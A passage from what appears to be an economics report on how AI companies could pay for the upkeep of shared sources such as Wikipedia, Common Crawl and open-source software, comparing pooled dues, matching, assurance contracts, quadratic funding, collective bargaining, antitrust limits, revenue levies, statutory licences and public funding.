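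The model also simplifies who pays for open source. Employees who maintain a library as part of their job lose no income when fewer people read its documentation. Koren and colleagues judge that company and foundation money falls well short of the 84% in many areas, but they don't measure the share. They also note that their model treats all packages alike apart from quality, whereas a library deep inside other software never had many direct visitors. A small business like Tailwind is probably more exposed than Linux, which large companies pay engineers to maintain.

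### Paying maintainers by use

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often coding agents use their packages. The agents already record which packages they load, so they could produce an audited count with little extra work and little data about users. If AI companies earned $10 billion a year from coding tools and put 1% into the pool, it would receive $100 million a year, eight times the March grant. A package accounting for 0.1% of use would receive $100,000 a year.

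This would reward maintainers for the use that no longer brings them visitors, and no lab would have to judge which projects deserve support. But much depends on the counting rule. An agent that installs one package often installs dozens of others that it depends on, and a rule that counted only the first would miss libraries like OpenSSL. If every load earned money, a maintainer could write a program that loaded the same package all day. Newer packages would also get little if agents mostly recommend ones that are already popular.

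Koren and colleagues think the fund needs coordination among AI companies more than new technology, but that coordination is difficult. Open-source licences give maintainers no right to charge for use, so companies' payments would be voluntary. A company that didn't contribute could charge less for its coding tool while its agents used the same packages. The payments would also be far larger than $2.5 million, so the publicity might no longer justify them.

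Money would not replace everything that direct users contribute. In the past, someone who fixed a small bug might learn how the project worked and eventually become one of its maintainers. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* argues that people who have an agent fix the bug may learn very little about the project. A well-funded project could hire a new maintainer, but most packages in the registries would receive far too little from the fund to pay one.

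## Voluntary collective funding: pools, matching and conditional pledges

A fund that paid maintainers by use would need AI companies to contribute together, as would most plans that go beyond single gifts. Economists have designed several arrangements to make this easier. To compare them, suppose again that five labs rely on a source whose upkeep costs $100 million a year and is worth $40 million to each lab. An equal share of the cost is $20 million.

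The effect of a funding shortfall depends on whether upkeep can be partly funded. If it can, as Wikipedia's mostly can, each dollar is worth 40 cents to every lab, and raising $80 million provides four-fifths of the benefit. Common Crawl is closer to the all-or-nothing case, in which the same $80 million would provide no benefit.

### A shared fund with published dues

In the simplest arrangement, a foundation asks each lab for $20 million a year and publishes the names of those that pay. If all five pay, each comes out $20 million ahead. But when upkeep is divisible, a lab that doesn't pay saves $20 million and loses upkeep worth only $8 million to it, a net gain of $12 million. Publishing the names gives the lab enough reason to pay only if it expects to lose more than $12 million in goodwill by being left off the list, or more than almost $17 million at the 15% rivalry used earlier. The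 joint open-source grant of March 2026 suggests that labs will pay for goodwill, but probably only about $2.5 million each.

A visible list can also persuade labs that would pay if others did. Benjamin Franklin advised fundraisers to start with people who were sure to give and then show their names to the doubtful. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put Purdue University students in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, with every contribution shown on screen. Without any special incentive, successful campaigns had raised an average of 209 after one minute, and failed ones 129. Students were less likely to give later when others had given little early on. The experiment had no version with hidden contributions, so it doesn't measure the effect of making them visible.

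Setting the dues is harder than publishing them. Equal dues would overcharge a small lab, while dues based on each source's value to a lab would encourage labs to understate that value. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, quotes Samuelson's view that public goods give everyone a selfish interest in sending such "false signals." Dues based on revenue would be harder to dodge but would charge a company for business unrelated to the source.

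### Matching

Under matching, a foundation or government adds a fixed amount to every dollar a lab gives. If each dollar of upkeep is worth 40 cents to the lab, it breaks even with a match of $1.50, because its dollar then buys $2.50 of upkeep. With any larger match, the lab gains by giving even if no other lab does.

| | Lab's return on a dollar of upkeep | Match at which giving breaks even | Paid by the five labs | Paid by the funder |
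|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | $0.40 | $1.50 | $40 million | $60 million |
| 15% rivalry | $0.16 | $5.25 | $16 million | $84 million |

The funder therefore has to pay most of the cost. It should also set a separate limit on the gifts it matches from each lab, which is $8 million in the case without rivalry. With a single limit for the whole group, each lab would wait for the others to use it up.

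Labs could do without an outside funder if each signed a contract to add 40 cents to every dollar that any other lab gives. When one lab gives a dollar, the other four add $1.60, and the resulting $2.60 of upkeep returns $1.04 to that lab. To cover the bill, each lab would give about $7.7 million of its own and pay $12.3 million in matches, for the usual total of $20 million. If one lab refused to sign, each dollar the others gave would return only 88 cents to the giver, so they would stop giving and the lab that refused would lose nearly everything it stood to gain. At 15% rivalry the contract fails, because the labs then lose money even when all of them pay.

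Small donations are often matched. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) report in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* that New York City has matched small campaign contributions at six to one, up to $175, and they complain that funders often choose their rates arbitrarily. In 2005 the economists Dean Karlan and John List tested different match rates in letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but offering two or three dollars per dollar donated worked no better than offering one. A lab's finance department would probably care more about the rate than those donors did, but nobody has tested this.

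### Pledges that bind only together

An assurance contract makes pledges binding only if they reach the target in total. A lab therefore no longer has to be 84% sure that each rival will contribute before it commits $20 million to an all-or-nothing source.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a version in which people pledge any amount they like towards a streetlight and get their money back if the total falls short. They found equilibria in which the pledges exactly cover the cost and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. In other equilibria, the pledges fall short. If each of the five labs pledges $10 million, one lab would have to raise its pledge to $60 million to reach the target, which is more than the source is worth to it, so no lab gains by changing its pledge.

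Bagnoli and Lipman consider such failures fragile. A lab that expects the campaign to fail risks nothing by pledging more, and its pledge might matter if the others give more than it expects, so a careful lab should pledge a serious amount. The argument assumes that every lab knows what the source is worth to all the others and that pledging takes no time or money. If a pledge requires weeks of legal work and a board vote, a pessimistic lab won't make one, and the campaign will fail as the other pessimistic labs expected.

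Tabarrok's remedy is to pay people for pledging to a campaign that fails. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, has a sponsor collect a fixed price from each signatory if enough people sign and pay each signatory a bonus if too few do. The table gives a lab's gain in millions of dollars when the bonus is $1 million:

| Other labs that sign | All five must sign, at $20 million each: sign / stay out | Four must sign, at $25 million each: sign / stay out |
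|---|---|---|
| Four | 20 / 0 | 15 / 40 |
| Three | 1 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Two or fewer | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

If the contract requires all five labs to sign, each lab does better by signing, whatever the others do. All five sign, the source gets its $100 million, and the sponsor never pays a bonus. If four signatures are enough, each lab would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, because it would get the source for free. But requiring all five lets a single lab block the contract, for example one whose private data make the source worth less than $20 million to it.

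Rivalry makes the contract fail. At 15%, the source's survival is worth only $16 million to each lab, so no lab wants its signature to trigger a $20 million payment. Tabarrok shows that in such a case the contract will end up one signature short. Four labs would sign and the fifth would not, so the source would close and the sponsor would pay $4 million in bonuses.

The sponsor therefore has to know roughly what the source is worth to each lab, and labs would keep that secret. Suppose each lab's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $80 million, which keeps the average at $40 million. The source would then be worth more to the five labs than its $100 million cost about 97% of the time. Yet by Tabarrok's formulas, a sponsor that set its terms to maximise profit would succeed only about 14% of the time, and one content to break even about 34%. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance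 contracts*, a LessWrong post, extends this objection to large groups. When people's values are uncertain, the money such a contract can raise grows only with the square root of the number of people, so a hundred times as many people would raise about ten times as much. This is a bigger problem for a campaign among Wikipedia's readers than for one among five labs.

Upkeep that can be partly funded causes a different problem, because a contributor can cut its pledge and still get some of the benefit. Bagnoli and Lipman give an example in which two neighbours each value a first streetlight at, say, $1,000 and a second at $700. One light costs $1,000 and two cost $2,300. The neighbours should buy both, but if each pledges $1,150, either can withdraw $1,000 and still get one light, losing only $700 in value. Collecting for one light at a time solves this by making each round all-or-nothing. Wikipedia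 could also raise money in steps, but the Wikimedia Foundation would have to be willing to return $80 million if a round fell $20 million short. Labs would doubt its willingness, and a lab that expected the foundation to keep the money would do better to stay out. Buterin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Tabarrok's contract, which depends on a sudden jump in value at the target.

The laboratory evidence for bonuses is good. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, every project was worth at least half as much again as it cost. These were the results:

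| Refund terms | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Money back only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Money back plus 20% | 60.5% | 29 |
| Money back plus 20%, for pledges in the first minute only | 67.0% | 50 |

More than half of these worthwhile projects failed with a plain refund, and a third still failed with the best bonus. The difference in failure rates between the two bonus schemes could be chance, but the early bonus cost the sponsor less because students pledged sooner instead of waiting for the last seconds. The gains from extra successes were enough to cover the bonuses. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) adds that offering a bonus is evidence of a project's quality, since a sponsor with a weak project would expect to pay out. As in the older contribution experiments, the students weren't competitors, so the results are weak evidence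 of how competing labs would behave.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a form of matching that favours many small donors over a few large ones. A project gets the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a sponsor pays whatever the donations don't cover. A project with a hundred $1 donations gets $10,000, while a project with one $100 donation gets $100 and no match. Buterin and colleagues prove that if donors are selfish and act separately, each project gets the amount that is best for everyone, provided the sponsor's money doesn't run out.

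If five labs each give $4 million, the square roots of their gifts (in millions) add up to 10. The source therefore gets $100 million, of which the sponsor pays $80 million. For equal donors, this is a four-to-one match, which is more than labs need without rivalry but less than the 5.25-to-one match they need at 15%. If the sponsor scaled the formula down until labs were just willing to give, it would pay $60 million, the same as under ordinary matching, so the extra complexity has no benefit with five equal labs.

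When labs are unequal, quadratic funding is worse than ordinary matching in one respect, because it adds the least to each extra dollar from the largest donor. If one lab gives $64 million and four others give $1 million each, another dollar from the large lab raises the source's funding by $1.50, while another dollar from a small lab raises it by $12.

Labs could also cheat the formula. A lab that gives $20 million alone gets no match, but if it sends $4 million through each of five subsidiaries, it triggers $80 million. Buterin and colleagues call fraud and collusion the central weaknesses and consider identity checks essential. They expect large conspiracies to fail because members can gain by secretly withholding their share. In their example, 100 people each put in $1,000 and split the proceeds for a profit of $9,000 apiece, but a member who secretly contributes nothing makes $9,801.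 Five labs that can see one another's payments would find it much easier to keep such an agreement.

Quadratic funding is more promising when labs provide the matching money and programmers make the small donations that determine how it is divided. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has worked roughly like this for open-source software, with corporations and foundations usually supplying pools of $50,000 to $200,000. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight people who had run funding rounds on Gitcoin, and six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. One said donors picked projects they already knew instead of comparing them all.

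Miller and colleagues prove that if donors care about one another, the formula gives their projects too much. They designed a replacement that accounts for connections between donors, and Gitcoin's community used it in 89% of rounds over the next year and a half, paying out just over $4 million. This experience is useful for deciding how to divide a pool among many projects, but it offers little guidance on how to raise $100 million for one.

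### Bargaining as a group

Contributors and hosts could also organise and demand payment. In the Data Leverage Newsletter, Vincent advises people who create data to bargain through collectives, equipped with estimates of what their data are worth to a model, standard contracts and a way to enforce them. The intermediary that Farboodi and colleagues propose would play a similar role.

Joint bargaining helps most when one host's content can replace another's. If two sites hold nearly the same answers, a lab that would pay $40 million for one will pay almost nothing for the second, so the sites undercut each other. Together they could ask for the full $40 million.

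In a data strike, contributors withhold new work until labs pay, though labs keep the old articles. Under an open licence, strikers can't withhold articles only from the labs that refuse to pay. If one lab settled the strike, its rivals would benefit for free, so each lab would wait for another to settle. The strikers could avoid this by promising to return only when the labs' combined payments reached $100 million, which would turn the strike into an assurance contract run by the contributors.

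The strikers have a free-rider problem of their own, since anyone who keeps writing will share in whatever the others win. The problem is smaller because a few people do most of the work on these sites, so a strike doesn't need many members. But programmers who use coding agents contribute to the labs' private pools, as Vincent and Pham point out, and they would have to change their settings or give up the tool to stop.

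Field evidence on contributor protests is discouraging. In June 2023 volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to protest against new charges for data access. Reddit kept the charges and pressured the moderators to reopen. Stack Overflow restored answers that contributors had deleted in protest at its OpenAI deal. Both protests targeted hosts, which control the archive and can undo much of the damage, so they did not directly test a strike against labs over payment for an openly available source.

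Refund bonuses, paid to people who agree to a deal that then fails, might help a collective to recruit. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in which a buyer needed several owners to sell, and owners who held out could earn more. With the bonus, 35% more owners sold by the second half of the sessions, and deals went through nearly twice as often. A writers' collective that needed most of its members to accept a licence would face much the same problem with holdouts.

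### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts what labs can agree on when they pay for something together, because they are competitors. In the United States, it is illegal for competing buyers to fix the price they will pay a supplier, just as it is for competing sellers to fix the price they charge. The Supreme Court decided this in 1948 in a case about refiners who had agreed on what to pay farmers for sugar beets. Courts judge most other cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

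| What the labs agree | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each gives to a foundation whose work is free to all | Low risk, if each lab can still buy or give elsewhere |
| They negotiate one licence with a publisher | Depends on their combined market power and on whether each may deal separately |
| None will pay Reddit more than a set amount | Buyers' cartel |
| All add the same surcharge to customers' bills to cover their dues | Price-fixing |

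A lawful fund could turn into a cartel if its members agreed to pay nothing beyond their dues. They could reduce the risk by admitting any lab that wants to join, letting the foundation set the budget, and having an outside accountant handle figures that competitors shouldn't share, such as each lab's traffic.

American companies have little official guidance on which collaborations antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines in 2000 that left most collaborations alone if the members' combined market share was 20% or less. The Biden administration withdrew them without a replacement, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on new guidelines, and the FTC (2026) accepted comments until 24 April. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according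 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*, the American Antitrust Institute asks the agencies to treat joint purchasing groups as a separate category and to take harm to suppliers as seriously as harm to customers. Such a rule would matter to publishers, who would be the suppliers if labs bought content as a group.

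The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to harm competition if the buyers' combined share is at most 15%, both in the market where they buy and in the one where they sell. The five largest labs would probably exceed 15%, so a joint licence would need a closer look, though it wouldn't automatically be illegal. The Commission distinguishes joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel, whose members agree on prices or terms among themselves but deal with the supplier separately.

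Officials are currently suspicious of cooperation among AI companies, mainly because the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A fund for maintaining shared sources wouldn't limit anyone's products, so it should be much easier to defend without an exemption.

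Contributors who organise also face legal limits. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Freelance writers who refused to license their work below an agreed price would run a similar risk, while labour law protects employees. Wikipedia's volunteers sell nothing, so a strike would be harder to treat as price-fixing, at least if they sought money for the Foundation and not themselves.

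### What the source has to provide

These arrangements need different things from the source they support:

| Arrangement | One recipient | A known bill | A visible list of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published dues | Needed, though it can be an intermediary | Helps to set the dues | Essential |
| Matching | Needed, though it can be an intermediary | Sets the funder's limit | The funder has to verify each gift |
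| Conditional pledges | Essential | Essential | Signatories need proof that the target was met |
| Quadratic funding | Not needed | Not needed | Donors' identities need checking |
| Group bargaining | A body that can sign for its members | Helps to set the demand | Needed to identify labs that haven't paid |

Money for Wikipedia would go to a single recipient, the Wikimedia Foundation, which publishes its budget. But that budget covers servers and staff, and nobody can put a price on a year of volunteer editing. The foundation would also have to stop letting Enterprise customers remain anonymous to provide a complete list of payers. Open-source software has thousands of recipients and no combined budget, but a body like Alpha-Omega can act as the single recipient for a defined job, such as a year of security engineers for the main package registries, and ask for pledges towards it.

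Common Crawl is the closest fit for a conditional pledge. It is one small nonprofit, it could publish what a year of crawling costs, and outsiders already know several of the labs that use it. A pledge to cover its yearly budget would also cost each lab far less than $20 million, so it would be a cheap way to test whether labs will sign.

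## Compulsory levies, statutory licences and public funding

A law can require every lab to support Common Crawl, including labs that would not sign a pledge to do so. If a government collected $10 million from each of the five labs in the contribution game and spent the money on upkeep, each lab would end with $20 million, the same as if all five had chosen to give.

Compulsory funding can also cover upkeep that the labs would never agree to pay for. At 15% rivalry, the labs would lose money even under a binding agreement, but a legislature can still require the funding if customers and readers gain more than the upkeep costs.

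The government then has to judge how much upkeep is worth and choose who gets the money, decisions that donors would otherwise make. Companies will also look for ways to fall outside the law.

A government can pay for the upkeep of human-curated sources with a levy, a compulsory charge on a class of companies that goes into a fund. It can also create a statutory licence, which lets companies use protected works without permission in return for a payment set by law or by a regulator. Or it can use general taxes.

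### Keller's levy

The best-developed levy proposal for shared sources is in *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025) by Paul Keller, director of policy at the think tank Open Future. Keller proposed a charge, set as a share of revenue, on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Some of the money would go to creators and rightholders, and the rest to public broadcasters, libraries and museums, open platforms and publicly run AI models. In Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), Keller acknowledged that the rate and the division of the money still needed work.

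Keller applies the charge to sales because nobody knows what a page will be worth when a lab copies it, and tracing later income back to that page is very difficult. Once a company sells a service, its revenue can be measured. Researchers, and developers who give their models away, owe nothing.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) proposed a more detailed version, in which a company would pay a percentage of what it earns in the EU from supplying access to models trained on public content, wherever it trained them. In return, copyright owners would lose their right under the 2019 copyright directive to opt out of AI training. They could still put their work behind a paywall and sell licences to it. The scheme would not cover retrieval.

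A single EU fund would collect the money. The larger part would go to rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Collecting societies, which gather royalties and share them out among many authors, would distribute this part. A fixed share would go to organisations that look after public content, such as museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Dividing that share, for example between Wikipedia and a regional museum, may be the hardest part of running the fund.

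The 2026 version gives most of the money to rightholders and drops publicly run AI models from the list of recipients. This departs from Keller's conditions in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* that a levy reach contributors outside the copyright system, help pay for public AI, and exempt research and open models. Whether the new version meets the condition on contributors depends on the size of the fixed share, which Open Future has not specified.

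Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, proposed a levy in March 2026 on every company selling AI models in Europe, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Payment would protect developers from liability for training on material that is accessible online. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, citing AFP, puts the rate at 1.0% to 1.5% of revenue. Mensch complains that Chinese developers ignore European copyright rules while European ones struggle with them, so a charge that everyone pays would suit Mistral better than the present rules. Open Future, which has its own proposal, consulted Mistral on it.

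### What to charge for

Khattar and Kostakis would base their "commons levy" on use instead of sales. They regard high-volume AI access to Wikipedia as a privileged commercial activity and want companies to pay for it through long-term contracts and usage-based charges. A government could also charge for the computing power used in training or the amount of data a lab copies.

| Base | Ease of measurement | Ways to avoid it | Reach over models trained abroad |
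|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy in domestic data centres; elsewhere officials need the lab's own figures | Train abroad, or train more efficiently | Only if sellers have to declare it |
| Data copied | Hard, because labs keep training sets secret and the same text appears many times | Train on synthetic text made from the originals | Weak, because copyright law generally stops at the border |
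| Local revenue | Easy from company accounts, unless AI is part of a larger product | Assign more of the price to the other parts | Strong |
| Crawling volume | Hosts can count requests but often can't tell who sent them | Disguise the crawler, or use bulk files | Strong, if the host can identify and bill the company |

A government could use both a charge per request and a charge on local revenue. The charge per request is a good way to pay for servers, because it also gives companies a reason to crawl less. The charge on revenue is a better way to pay for articles, because copying an article doesn't use it up and this charge doesn't depend on how much a lab copies.

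Tax offices have experience taxing revenue earned from local users. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2% on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and American companies pay it. AI revenue is harder to separate from a company's other revenue. Google shows AI Overviews for free beside its advertisements, and Microsoft sells its AI assistant as part of its office software. Open Future plans to count some uses as "deemed model access", presumably to cover companies that build their own models into such products.

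Even if a government can measure the revenue, it may struggle to keep the tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Global revenue would be a worse base than local revenue. If twenty countries each charged 2% of a lab's worldwide revenue, the lab would owe 40% of it. If each charged 2% of local revenue instead, the lab would owe at most 2% of its worldwide revenue. In 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, suggested an interim charge of 5% to 7% of global revenue. Keller objected that Voss had not specified whose revenue would count, or from what activity.

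### What one percent would bring Wikipedia

Suppose AI companies earn $20 billion a year from selling model access in the EU, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. A 1% levy would raise $200 million, almost as much as the Wikimedia Foundation's budget of $208.6 million.

Wikipedia would get only a small part of that under a split like Keller's. Suppose administration takes 10%, the stewards of public content get 40% of what remains, and Wikimedia gets a tenth of the stewards' money:

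| Levy rate | Total raised | For all stewards | For Wikimedia | Share of Wikimedia's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $72 million | $7.2 million | 3.5% |
| 1.5% | $300 million | $108 million | $10.8 million | 5.2% |
| 5% | $1 billion | $360 million | $36 million | 17.3% |

With a 1% levy, Wikimedia would receive less than the $8.3 million that Enterprise earned in the year to June 2025. Doubling its share of the stewards' money would help it as much as doubling the levy, at no extra cost to the labs. Campaigners for Wikipedia therefore have at least as much reason to seek a larger share as a higher levy.

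The levy could also replace some existing payments. Mensch says the fund would complement direct deals between creators and AI companies, but donations are easier to end than contracts. If the five companies decided that the levy met their obligations and didn't repeat their $12.5 million grant for open-source security, the loss would exceed Wikimedia's entire gain from a 1% levy.

### What sixty years of copying levies show

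Levies have addressed a similar problem in music. In the 1960s people began to tape songs at home, where record companies could not monitor copying. Germany responded in 1965 with a levy on tape recorders, and most EU countries later adopted similar schemes. Manufacturers and importers of phones, memory cards and other devices pay the levy to collecting societies, which distribute the money to authors, performers and producers.

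France's levy raises roughly a quarter of a billion euros a year, and French law reserves 25% of that for cultural projects such as festivals and training for artists. That rule is a useful precedent for Keller's fixed share because it directs some of the money to purposes other than paying individual rightholders.

A levy can also lose its base as technology changes. Canada put one on blank recording media, and the courts ruled that it could not cover digital music players. Its revenue fell from about 38 million Canadian dollars in 2004 to less than 3 million in 2016, although people were still copying music. Revenue from a levy on AI subscriptions could fall similarly if companies began charging in other ways.

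Collecting societies cost money to run, and royalties do not always reach the people owed them. GEMA, the German music society, spends about 15% of its income on administration. In 2021, streaming services gave a new US collective for songwriters' streaming royalties $424 million that they had been unable to match to the right people. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court ruled that VG Wort, the society for writers, had wrongly passed up to half of its authors' money to publishers. Lawmakers later restored a share for publishers, capped at a third.

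Popular works tend to get most of the money, because societies usually divide it by plays, sales or similar counts. Britain's public lending right, through which the government pays authors whose books libraries lend, limits this by capping each author at £6,600 a year. Paying by count also encourages cheating. In 2017 Spanish police raided SGAE, the country's main music society, over suspicions that some members were collecting inflated royalties for music that television channels played in the middle of the night. A payment for each use by an AI agent would need safeguards against similar cheating.

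Individual payments would make little sense for Wikipedia. $7.2 million divided among its roughly 250,000 active editors would come to about $29 each. The same money could employ dozens of engineers, which supports Keller's preference for funding institutions over tracing individuals.

### India's blanket licence

India has put forward one of the most specific official plans. On 8 December 2025 a government committee published a working paper proposing to let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, without asking permission, in return for royalties (LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue to a new central body, which would pass the money to collecting societies for each type of work.

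*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, describes weaknesses in the licensing plan. Indian copyright law applies only to copying in India, so a developer could train elsewhere and still sell to Indian customers. The plan has no revenue threshold, so a start-up would owe royalties before it made a profit. The licence would also excuse past training on pirated works. Government nominees would dominate the committee that sets the rates, while developers and rightholders would have one seat each.

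The centre also thinks the payments would be too small to encourage anyone to write. Anyone could register without showing that a developer had used their work. If ten million people shared $200 million, each would get $20.

The plan has since stalled. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that in July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using a news agency's articles. The court found provisionally that training on them was lawful. If that view prevails, Parliament would have to impose the royalty on companies that had not infringed copyright. The committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it had still not appeared in October.

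### What the European Union is considering

The European Union has no draft law yet. The European Commission asked for evidence in May 2026 and ran a consultation from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a proposal may follow in early 2027.

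In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament opposed the kind of bargain Keller and Mensch want, in which developers get a comprehensive training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Parliament prefers voluntary collective licences for each sector, in which owners can still refuse. It also wants the EU to apply its copyright law to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, and to bar models that don't comply. It asked the Commission to examine how online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives can be sustained.

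On 17 November, Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026), and three days later the group had grown to 15 (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). Germany wants AI companies to pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work in it. Authors would not have to prove that a lab trained on their work, and European law would apply even if the training took place abroad (Cornelißen, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, 2026). The government had not published the full proposal by 28 November.

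An economic study published by the European Parliament (2025) favours compulsion more than Parliament itself does. It compared several regimes and found that a statutory licence, with a regulator setting the royalty, served society best under most assumptions. Licensing markets alone did worse, partly because reaching agreement with so many owners is expensive.

### Paying from general taxes

In the textbook solution, the government funds a public good with taxes, up to the level that satisfies Samuelson's rule. Tax funding avoids having to define AI revenue or trace who copied what. It also spreads the cost over readers and other businesses, who benefit from Wikipedia and open-source software too.

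Germany has done this for software since 2022 through its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. The fund pays for maintenance, which ordinary research grants rarely cover, and had committed more than 20 million euros by 2025. The GNOME desktop project received 1 million euros and the FreeBSD operating system about 686,000. In 2025 GitHub backed a study that recommended a European version with 350 million euros from the EU's next long-term budget. That is about 50 million a year, four times the labs' joint grant of March 2026. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would be among the beneficiaries.

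Governments can free-ride as well. Germany produces less than 5% of the world's economic output. If the benefits of repairing open-source software are spread in proportion to output, a euro spent on repairs that brings the world two euros in benefits returns less than ten cents to Germany. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the funding to others, just as each lab does. Germany pays partly because it worries about the security of the software its own companies and ministries use.

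Public AI models are a less direct answer. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training data is also open. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million that year to open models at the Allen Institute for AI. Keller wants such models because a few companies could otherwise control access to knowledge. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reported in *Open Future advocates a radical idea* (2025) that not everyone at a Brussels panel was enthusiastic.

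Building a public model doesn't pay for the upkeep of its sources, however. Like a commercial model, it uses their articles and can divert their readers. It helps only if its operators design it to give something back, for example by publishing useful conversations with users' consent. Tarkowski and Valdelli want Wikimedia to build such services with public developers by 2030, so that readers who use AI still reach a place where they can contribute. Until then, public models may compete with the sources for funding.

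### Innovation, publishers and politicians

A levy of 1.5% of revenue would add at most 30 cents to a $20 subscription. Customers would probably pay most of that, since users largely bear the cost of royalties, according to the study for Parliament, and Google added a 2% surcharge to British advertisements after Britain introduced its tax. That seems a tolerable price for better sources. Critics call a levy a tax on innovation, and a revenue levy does fall on companies that are losing money. Their objection is stronger against a charge of 7% or a tax on global revenue. A minimum threshold would protect start-ups, and exempting research would protect people who sell nothing.

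The more serious danger is that publishers will capture the money. Volunteer editors lack the lobbyists and collecting societies that publishers and music companies have. India's plan pays only rightholders who register, and Mensch's fund is for new content and the cultural sector. The European debate is mostly about creators' pay, which is a fair concern, but paying creators would not keep Wikipedia's articles up to date.

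Supporters of the commons could ask for a fixed share in the law, like France's 25%. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for the Commission's consultation, goes further and asks for a general fund for open information, financed by a levy, with no individual right to payment. One likely reason is that such a right fits badly with open licences, since creators who use them have generally agreed to forgo royalties. Under Open Future's scheme, creators could not waive their claim, so lawmakers would have to decide what happens to money earned by authors who did not want it.

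Any fund could also give politicians influence over an encyclopedia. The Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant in 2025 because the terms restricted its diversity programmes, including work the grant did not cover. Governments can also be unreliable payers. Spain replaced its private-copying levy with a payment from the state budget, and the total fell from about 115 million euros in 2011 to 5 million. The EU's top court rejected the arrangement in 2016, and Spain went back to a levy the next year.

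Refusing public money doesn't prevent political pressure, either. In April 2025 the top federal prosecutor in Washington threatened the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status, although the government wasn't funding Wikipedia. A fund can protect its recipients by fixing their shares in law and leaving the rest to an independent body. German public broadcasting works roughly like this. When one state blocked a rise in the broadcasting fee, the Constitutional Court imposed it in 2021. The legal scholar Josef Drexl proposes a separate citizen levy for journalism, with voters choosing each year which publishers receive the money (heise online's *Legal scholars*). Readers could choose among open projects in the same way, though the best-known would probably receive the most.

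The Wikimedia Foundation could lose $7.2 million a year without much trouble, so a government would gain little by threatening to withhold that amount. If a levy paid half the Foundation's budget, the threat would be serious, and the Foundation would need a cap on public money like the one it already applies to Enterprise.

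## Whether a lab would defect, and what would stop it

Unlike a tax office collecting a levy, a voluntary fund can't pursue a company that doesn't pay, so it lasts only if each member does better by paying than by defecting. Defecting means breaking or leaving the arrangement while still benefiting from what the others pay for.

If the five labs in the contribution game decide only once, defecting always pays. But real labs would face the same decision every year, so each would have to consider how the others will respond. Suppose each lab gives $10 million a year, and all have agreed to stop permanently if any one does. While all five give, each ends the year with $20 million. A lab that defects ends the first year with $26 million and every later year with $10 million, because nobody gives anymore. It gains $6 million once and loses $10 million in every year after that.

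Whether a lab defects depends on how much it values future money, which economists express as a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. At that factor, losing $10 million every year from next year on is as bad as losing $90 million today, so no sensible lab would defect to gain $6 million.

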